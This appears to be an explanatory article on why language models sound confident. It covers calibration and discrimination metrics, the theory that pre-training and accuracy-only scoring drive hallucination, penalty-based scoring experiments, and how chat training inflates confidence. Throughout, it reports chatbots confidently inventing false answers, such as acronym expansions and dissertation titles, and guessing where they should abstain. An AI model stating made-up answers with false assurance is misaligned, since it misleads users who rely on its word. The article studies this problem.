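# Why language models sound confident, and whether their confidence reflects understanding

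## What does it mean for a chatbot to be confident?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They answer questions in fluent, assured prose, and a wrong answer often reads just like a right one. People naturally call such a chatbot confident, but in research on language models "confidence" can mean at least four different quantities. Some are visible in the answer and others are internal to the model, and one can be high when another is low.

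### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", as Keller and Eisenmann illustrate in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that adjust each one based on the surrounding text. If "baseball" appears earlier in a passage, the vector for "bat" can lose its animal features. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. The model uses the last of them to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities sum to 1.

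To generate text, the software draws one token from that distribution, as in a weighted lottery, adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again. It produces even a ten-page essay by repeating these steps. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) use the example "Who directed Fight Club?" The first draw may give "David". The model then computes a new distribution from the question plus "David", and the next draw may give "Fincher".

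Training sets the probabilities. In the first phase, pre-training, the network predicts the next token in document after document, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters so that the token that actually came next would have received more probability. The network learns facts in the process, since it must carry a fact in some form to reliably complete "Paris is the capital of". But the objective is still to predict the text, so where the training documents are wrong about something or never mention it, pre-training doesn't directly push the network towards the truth.

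A network at this stage is a base model. It can already act as a crude assistant if someone lays out the input as a dialogue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early recipe that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, and the model continued the pattern. In post-training, developers train the model further on dialogues, adjusting its parameters to make helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful or inaccurate ones less so, often using human raters' judgements as the signal. The finished chatbot still draws one token at a time from a distribution, but post-training has changed which replies are probable, and therefore their tone.

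### Four kinds of confidence

Suppose a chatbot answers the film question with "David Fincher directed *Fight Club*." The answer has a confident tone because it doesn't include "I think" or "probably". Tone depends only on wording, so a reader can judge it without knowing anything about the machine. To measure it across thousands of answers, researchers usually have another language model score how decisive each passage sounds, from 0 to 1. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, checked such scores against human ratings and found close agreement on short texts, with a correlation of 0.88.

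A chatbot's stated confidence, which papers often call verbalized confidence, is the answer it gives when a user asks how sure it is. The answer can be a number, such as "95%", or a phrase, such as "fairly sure". Either way, it is more generated text. The chatbot produces "95" by the same kind of random draw that produced "Fincher", and nothing in that procedure guarantees that the number measures anything.

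Token probability comes from the distribution itself. An answer usually has several tokens, so researchers need to combine their probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean, which keeps a long name from scoring low merely because it is long. If "David" had a probability of 0.80 and "Fincher" after it 0.98, the answer would score about 0.89. Another method presents the claim to the model as a true-or-false question and uses the probability of "True". These probabilities apply to particular wordings, however. A model may divide its probability among "David Fincher", "Fincher" and "The director was", although all three lead to the same answer. One way around this is to ask the question many times and count how often each answer appears. In Keeling and Street's illustration, 95 answers of "David Fincher" in 100 trials would suggest a confidence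 of about 95%, while 40 for Fincher, 35 for Sofia Coppola and 25 for Quentin Tarantino would suggest about 40%.

The remaining kind is an internal confidence signal, a pattern in the activations that predicts whether the answer is correct. To look for one, researchers record the activations while a model answers many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the mark from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not whether the model uses it. This signal also differs from token probability. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work that found information about confidence in the activations that token probabilities lack.

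The four also differ in who can access them. Any user can read the tone or ask for a number. Token probabilities require the model's output distribution, which many commercial services do not provide, and probes require its activations, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes in its survey of methods.

An answer's token probability is defined only for a specific prompt, and it can vary widely between prompts even when the answer and its stated confidence stay the same. Kim and Kang tested this with five open chat models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. The token probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which asked for a best guess and a probability.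 Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction, presumably because a bare question leaves a chat model many ways to open its reply and a request for a short guess leaves few.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a wider comparison, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. They asked 30 open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probability that each model gave to its chosen option. When they averaged over whole tasks, the correlation was a moderate 0.48, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Question by question, the average correlation was 0.135. The second figure is the relevant one for a user deciding whether to trust a single answer. The low correlation does not show that the models' ratings are wrong, because token probabilities are themselves an imperfect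 guide to uncertainty, as Zhang and colleagues stress.

Different measures of confidence can even rank the same two models in opposite orders. Gani and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Averaged over five test sets, QwQ-32B scored higher than a smaller DeepSeek model on a confidence measure that draws on activations (0.81 against 0.73) but lower on one based on token probabilities alone (0.69 against 0.77). These are averages over long chains of reasoning, so they are weaker evidence about any single answer than Kim and Kang's experiment.

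### Calibration and discrimination

Whichever kind of confidence one measures, there are two separate things to ask of it. One is whether its level is right. A source of answers is calibrated if confidence agrees with success: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the answers:

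ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. In the 90% group the accuracy is 45 ÷ 60, or 75%, a gap of 0.15. In the 60% group it is 24 ÷ 40, or 60%, so there is no gap. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, where a perfect score is 0. The chatbot is overconfident, but only in the answers it gave at 90% confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) that chat models tend to score worse on this measure than the base models they come from.

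A chatbot can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores are useless for deciding which answers to check. The chatbot in the example was right 69 times out of 100, so if it had attached "69%" to every answer, its ECE would have been zero. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated in the same way.

Such a forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity, as Steyvers and Peters explain in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025). Researchers often measure it with a statistic called AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and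 0.5 means chance. The forecaster who always says 69% scores exactly 0.5, and the chatbot in the example scores little better, at about 0.58. Replacing each of the chatbot's "90%" ratings with "75%" would fix its calibration and reduce its ECE to zero, but its AUROC would stay at 0.58 because the order of the answers would not change.

A model's stated confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones and still be too high. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the probabilities that a forecasting model stated with those that a probe read from its activations. The stated probabilities distinguished right forecasts from wrong ones about as well as the probe's did, with an AUROC of 0.758 against 0.756. But stated probabilities above 50% tended to be too high, and the expected calibration error was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the probe's.

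*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. Because the number hardly varies, it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Probes on the same questions reached AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8, so the models contained some information about correctness that their stated confidence did not reflect.

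The choice of measure can also determine which kind of confidence looks better. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the stated numbers had an average AUROC of 0.70. Token probability, measured on the same answers, scored 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the original prompt, so it was worse than the stated numbers in one setting and better in the other. Readers need to know the prompt and the metric to assess a claim such as "models know more than they say".

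Calibration measures how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) uses the term faithful calibration for agreement between the confidence an answer's words convey and the model's internal confidence. A model can meet this second standard and fail the first. If its internal confidence is 90%, its words convey 90%, and it is right half the time, its words are faithful but its confidence is badly calibrated, and making it more candid would not make it more reliable.

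### Hallucination and abstention

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. OpenAI's page defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, add the word "confident". Confidence matters here because a wrong title offered as a guess would have warned the reader. The example also shows that a chatbot can sound confident in every reply while its answers vary across attempts. That variation was a sign of uncertainty, but a reader could not have detected it from a single reply.

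Instead of giving a wrong answer, a chatbot can abstain, for instance by saying "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models that guess instead of abstaining to students facing a hard exam. A chatbot that always abstained would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. Abstaining on the right questions is hard, and it depends more on discrimination than on calibration. If the chatbot in the worked example withheld its 40 less confident answers, it would avoid 16 errors but lose 24 correct answers, and its accuracy on the rest would rise only from 69% to 75%. With better discrimination, it could avoid more errors while losing fewer correct answers. Liu and colleagues point out that in a clinic, a well-placed "I don't know" can send a case to a doctor for review.

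### Intelligence, understanding and consciousness

None of these measurements settles whether a model is confident in the way a person is. Philosophers call a degree of belief a "credence", a mental state that helps explain what someone does. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models generally mean it literally, and that it is at least plausible that models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They add that current techniques may fail to measure credences even if models have them. A model could produce well-calibrated percentages by imitating how a careful person talks.

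Three larger questions lie behind this, and people often confuse them: whether a system is intelligent, whether it understands, and whether it is conscious. Intelligence, in the sense that matters here, is about what a system can do, such as solve problems, learn and cope with unfamiliar tasks. Understanding is about whether it grasps what something means and how the parts relate, and philosophers disagree about what that takes. Consciousness is about whether it feels anything. A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the others. A chess program can beat every human player without anyone supposing that it enjoys winning, and a newborn baby presumably feels pain long before it understands much. Language models performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Keller and Eisenmann cite this result as a clear jump in ability, but they describe what it reveals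 about the models' underlying cognition as highly disputed.

People can slip from talking about ability to talking about thought, as in the joke that computers are not intelligent but only think they are. The discussion below covers intelligence and understanding, not consciousness.

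## Why do language models guess instead of saying "I don't know"?

In November 2025 Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT said the letters have several meanings and gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common. Claude named a stock-market fund, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were made up. One real organization with those initials is the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots searched the web or said that it didn't know.

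Kalai and colleagues open their account of hallucination with this example. They published it as an OpenAI paper in September 2025 and a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that learning to predict text leads a base model to produce some falsehoods even if all its training documents are true. Later training could remove these, but the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know", so developers end up favouring models that guess.

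### Errors from pre-training

The argument about pre-training starts from an easier task than writing an answer: looking at a finished text and deciding whether it is valid. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test made up half of valid texts, which appear as often as they do in the training data, and half of errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above a cut-off, the text counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. The cut-off is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem then links the two tasks:

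rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid texts ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The fraction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ (delta), measures a particular kind of miscalibration, and pre-training tends to make it small. If we ignore both terms, a model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misclassifies texts.

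The factor of two arises because errors make up only half of the test. If the model gives an erroneous text a probability above the cut-off, it generates that text with at least that probability, but the text's share of the test is only half the cut-off. Each percentage point of this kind of misclassification therefore comes with at least two points of generated error. The model can also misclassify valid texts by giving them too little probability. If it is calibrated, the total probability it gives to texts below the cut-off matches their share of the training data. The few valid texts can account for very little of that total, since each has a probability below the cut-off, and the rest goes to errors.

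For example, if a person's birthday never appears in the training data, the model has no information about which of the 365 dates is right. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. That is correct for the 364 wrong dates but incorrect for the true one, which makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. By the theorem, the error rate is then at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

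### Facts that appear only once

The number of such gaps in a model depends on how many facts its training data lacks. Nobody can count those missing facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate them. In a large sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is close to the chance that the next item will be new. If a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies and 200 of them are each the only one of their species, the next butterfly has about a one in five chance of being a new species.

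Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. The unavoidable errors fall on birthdays missing from the data, and the birthdays that appear exactly once are used to estimate how many are missing. The model may have memorised the ones that appear once. The proof uses the fact that training cannot depend on an answer that is missing from the data. Such an answer can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training, so no training method could anticipate it.

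The "at least 20%" figure is a simplification, because the full theorem subtracts a correction that shrinks as the data grows. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples, the correction is about 2 percentage points, so the minimum error rate is about 18%. With one million examples, the correction is about 12 points and the minimum falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can do about as well as the bound allows, so in this setting the lowest achievable error rate is close to the once-seen share.

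The result assumes that the training data contains no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that the model faces questions in the same proportions as in its training data. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where these assumptions fail. They also assume that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, and the model can make fewer errors when this isn't true. Birthdays fit this last assumption well, but a model can often guess a stranger's native language from their name and country, so the theorem may overstate the errors for facts like that.

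Spelling doesn't have this problem because it follows patterns. A model that has read enough English can rule out "Greatings" in a sentence it has never seen. OpenAI compares learning patterns and learning arbitrary facts to two ways of sorting pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm could learn to tell each animal's birthday from its picture. Capital cities are arbitrary facts too, since a model couldn't work out from other facts about Australia that its capital is Canberra. However, documents repeat capitals so often that almost none appear only once, so the theorem doesn't imply that a model must get any of them wrong.

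Rare facts do not account for every hallucination. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. They attribute the error to the model's poor fit for the task, since it reads the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. Rarity is also unlikely to explain why chatbots have been notorious for inventing book and article references, since publications are usually mentioned several times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

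### Must a truthful model be badly calibrated?

Kalai and colleagues remark that a model that does not hallucinate should be poorly calibrated, although one would expect a truthful model to be better calibrated. They are using calibration in an unusual sense, measured by δ, which compares the model with its training data. For all the texts to which the model gives a probability above the cut-off, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their share of the training data. Training a model to predict text pushes this difference towards zero. If the model gave these texts too little probability overall, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, so training would tend to make that change.

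In a talk on the work, Santosh Vempala raised the objection that a model can avoid hallucination by always saying "I don't know". The theorem allows for this, because such a model puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in the training data, so δ is close to 1 and the minimum error rate it guarantees falls to zero. "Poorly calibrated" here means only that the model imitates its training text poorly. A chatbot could depart from its training text in this way and still be well calibrated in the usual sense.

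The usual calibration error doesn't measure hallucination either. Kalai and colleagues note that a model would get a perfect score if it gave only wrong answers and assigned each one 0% confidence.

So hallucination is not inevitable for a finished chatbot. The OpenAI paper gives the example of a system that answers only with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) contrasts this with a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The disagreement is largely about the definition of hallucination. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct output, which leaves no obvious room for abstention, while Kalai and colleagues accept "I don't know" as a valid reply.

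### How scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle remove hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues attribute their persistence to the way developers score models. Most tests report accuracy, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* for answering and 0 for saying "I don't know". Even a blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365. Abstaining never scores better than guessing, however unsure the model is, so guessing is what game theorists call a dominant strategy. Access to a search engine does not change this, because some searches fail, and a guess then still has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

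Scoring models only on accuracy can reverse their ranking. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of them correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Wei and colleagues made "not attempted" a separate grade and wanted models to skip questions they were unsure of, but developers often publish only accuracy.

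Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests that feature on popular leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which another language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Even there, saying "I don't know" may earn only 3 or 4, because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with some factual errors earns 5 or 6. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that four older tests also give no credit for it. When a question in these tests is ambiguous or its official answer is wrong, the score doesn't show whether a model sensibly declined to answer or simply failed.

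How these scores shape the models is the least tested part of the account. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that developers choose training data, designs and finished models partly by these scores, but they don't measure how much guessing this produces. They also acknowledge in their summary for OpenAI that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The link is more direct when the training reward follows the same rule. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, point out that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers commonly gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so training doesn't penalise guessing either. Training on human preferences can also favour assured answers, for different reasons.

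### Penalties for wrong answers

To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers, as some exams have long done. India's engineering and medical entrance exams use or have used such penalties, and so did earlier versions of the American SAT. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. If a model is 60% sure, the expected score from answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 75% the expected score is 0, the same as for abstaining, and above that answering is better. With a penalty of *L* points, answering is better only if the chance of being right exceeds *L* ÷ (1 + *L*).

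| Penalty for an error | Answering pays above | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Researchers have long scored models with penalties of this sort, usually without mentioning them in the question. Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the penalty, an approach they call an open rubric, because no single penalty suits every use. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does little harm, while inventing the capacity of a lift could kill someone. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores better under some penalties and a bold model under others, and developers have no reason to agree on which to use. If the question states the penalty, one model can do well under any of them by adjusting how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues also want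 established tests to state their penalties, because developers pay little attention to separate hallucination tests.

### The SimpleQA experiment

To see whether scoring could change which methods developers adopt, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the software kept the first answer, and if not, it returned "I don't know". The four models, since superseded, were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The notes to the published code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.)

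When the question included no scoring rule, the check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores at penalties of 0 and 1, and may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
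| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, however, the check raised every model's score, even when the question didn't mention the penalty. GPT-5's score, for instance, rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

With an open rubric, the check helped at every penalty, including zero, though the procedure at zero was different. When errors carry no penalty, there is no reason to abstain, so the software had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. Accuracy then rose by one or two points for each model. The experiment shows that a method given the scoring rule can avoid abstaining where that would lower its score, but it doesn't show that models can abstain without losing accuracy.

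Stating the scoring rule also removed the older model's advantage in the earlier comparison. In a new run without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and o4-mini answered 20.6%. When the question included the rule that only correct answers earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and answered 21.8% correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. Without the check, however, all four still answered too often. Their scores were negative at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% certainty. At a penalty of 9, fewer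 than 90% were right.

### Is it enough to change the scoring?

Mohamadi and colleagues found an even weaker response to stated penalties. They gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, told them they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong, and a penalty of 100 changed their behaviour hardly more than a penalty of 1. The results may differ from those on SimpleQA because SimpleQA tests obscure facts while these questions mostly test reasoning, or because some of the models were older. In either case, stating the penalty does not reliably make an existing model abstain.

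Penalties worked much better when Mohamadi and colleagues applied them during training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Trained with no penalty, the model gave wrong answers about 15% of the time. With a penalty of 1, that fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones, so it had learned to some extent which puzzles it was likely to get wrong. With a penalty of 20, it stopped answering altogether.

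For a slightly larger model on competition mathematics, a penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while accuracy fell very little, to 87.6% of all answers. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that training can bring the calibration of a model with 4 billion parameters close to that of the leading models, so knowing when to abstain seems partly separate from knowing the answers.

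These results support Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives, since changing the reward changed the behaviour. They give less support to the idea that one model can adapt to any stated penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with the penalty given in the prompt, and it became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose. It also did not match the models they had each trained for a single penalty.

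A different objection is that users may not want a chatbot that abstains. Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, argues in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that people expect an answer to almost any question. Xing expects that many users would leave if ChatGPT replied "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. The 30% is hypothetical, and Xing doesn't measure how users would react. The high abstention rates on SimpleQA don't show how often a chatbot would abstain in everyday use, because SimpleQA's questions are much more obscure than most of what people ask.

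In the version of the essay that Stuff published, Xing also argues that checking an answer's certainty will always take more computation than guessing, so companies that serve consumers have little reason to do it. The check in the SimpleQA experiment does take more computation, because it needs two answers and a comparison for every question. The argument applies less to the models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained, which can abstain in a single reply.

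Kalai and colleagues partly answer the worry about users. They argue that a model following open rubrics can make its best guess when someone asks for one and abstain when a mistake would be serious, so it doesn't have to abstain more everywhere. They would also like tests to reward models for hedging, leaving out a doubtful detail or asking what the user means. But they acknowledge that people rarely state how sure they want a chatbot to be. In ordinary use the model has to infer how much a mistake would matter, and a test that always states the penalty doesn't measure whether it can.

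## Why does chat training make models more sure of themselves?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) graphs the model's calibration before and after post-training, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic and professional subjects. The graphs compare the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the options A to D with how often those options were right. The two agreed closely for the base model, which OpenAI called "highly calibrated", but much less well after post-training. Both versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, so GPT-4 had not become less able.

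Base models tend to be calibrated because training to predict text corrects probabilities that are too high or too low. For example, if a model gives each of a set of answers a 70% probability but only 60% of them are right, lowering that probability improves its predictions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this argument from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. They proved part of it and tested the rest on four families of models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They measured confidence by how often a model's most common answer appeared in repeated attempts. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Their explanation for the effect of reasoning is that training can correct a model's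 confidence only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it will probably reach.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example replies, using the same objective as in pre-training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and an algorithm makes those with high rewards more probable. The reward can come from an automatic check of the answer or from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two replies a human rater would prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

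### How much calibration do models lose?

In June 2026 Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated OpenAI's comparison on MMLU with six open-weight models. Earlier work had tested the effects of post-training together with those of the chat template, the hidden markers that divide a conversation into the user's turns and the assistant's. To separate the two, Sanz-Guerrero's team tested each model as a base model, after post-training without the template, and after post-training with it, which is how the public uses chatbots. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the probabilities for all four answer options.

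| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised the error by 13.1 percentage points and the template added another 2.7, for a total of 15.8. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points from post-training and 1.1 from the template. The increase in error varied widely, from 5 points for the larger Llama to 36 for the smaller Gemma, so it probably depends a lot on how each developer trains its models.

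The pattern held when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models for their confidence. They presented each option in turn and recorded the probability of "True", a percentage, or a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". With all three methods, every model's chat version had a higher calibration error than its base version. But the base models' percentages were also poorly calibrated, with an average error of 0.39. A base model's token probabilities are well calibrated, but this doesn't carry over to the numbers it generates when asked for its confidence.

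Studies disagree on whether post-training worsens calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower calibration error and better discrimination than their base versions, across model sizes and three measures of confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite for the same family. The difference may come from the prompts and measures, which can greatly change how confident a model appears.

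Post-training doesn't always leave a chatbot overconfident. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six chatbots to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right with an average stated confidence of 67%, so it was underconfident. DeepSeek V4 got 23% right with an average confidence of 88%. Three short texts can't establish how confident either model is in general, but the gap between the two models is large.

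### Higher confidence in their own answers

The chat template also affects confidence by labeling an answer as the assistant's or the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the six models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn.

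| How the model reports confidence | Average rise in confidence | Average rise in calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total averaged 135% to 243% when the options came from the user, and 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own. This increase also appeared in school mathematics, in questions about common misconceptions and in questions without listed options. With GPT-5.2, the increase was 8 to 22 points.

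This result is surprising because chatbots are known for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with their users, which should make them more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. Placing an answer in the assistant's turn is enough to raise confidence, since the experiment did this with all four options, including ones the model would never have chosen.

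It also suggests an easy correction, copying the chatbot's answer into a user's message before asking the chatbot how sure it is. This brought calibration close to that of the base models, and sometimes made it better. It can't reduce accuracy, because the answer is already fixed. But it improves only the confidence rating, and the original answer still sounds just as confident.

### How rewards sharpen probabilities

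Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident even if the reward is perfectly accurate. Suppose that for some kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. A model that learns to predict the right answer does best by giving A a probability of 0.7. Now suppose instead that it earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If it answers A with probability *p*, its average reward is

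0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*

which is highest when *p* is 1. The model should always answer A, and its probability for A then no longer reflects the 30% chance of error. The same would happen if A were right only 51% of the time.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that maximising the likelihood of example text, as in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, tends to make a model calibrated, while maximising a reward concentrates probability on whatever scores slightly better. They argue that DPO has a similar effect to maximising a reward, because it widens the gap between preferred and rejected replies without setting a target for the probability of either.

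Their experiment supports half of this. They took Qwen3-4B, a chat model already trained with reinforcement learning, and trained it further in three ways on the same data.

| Further training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

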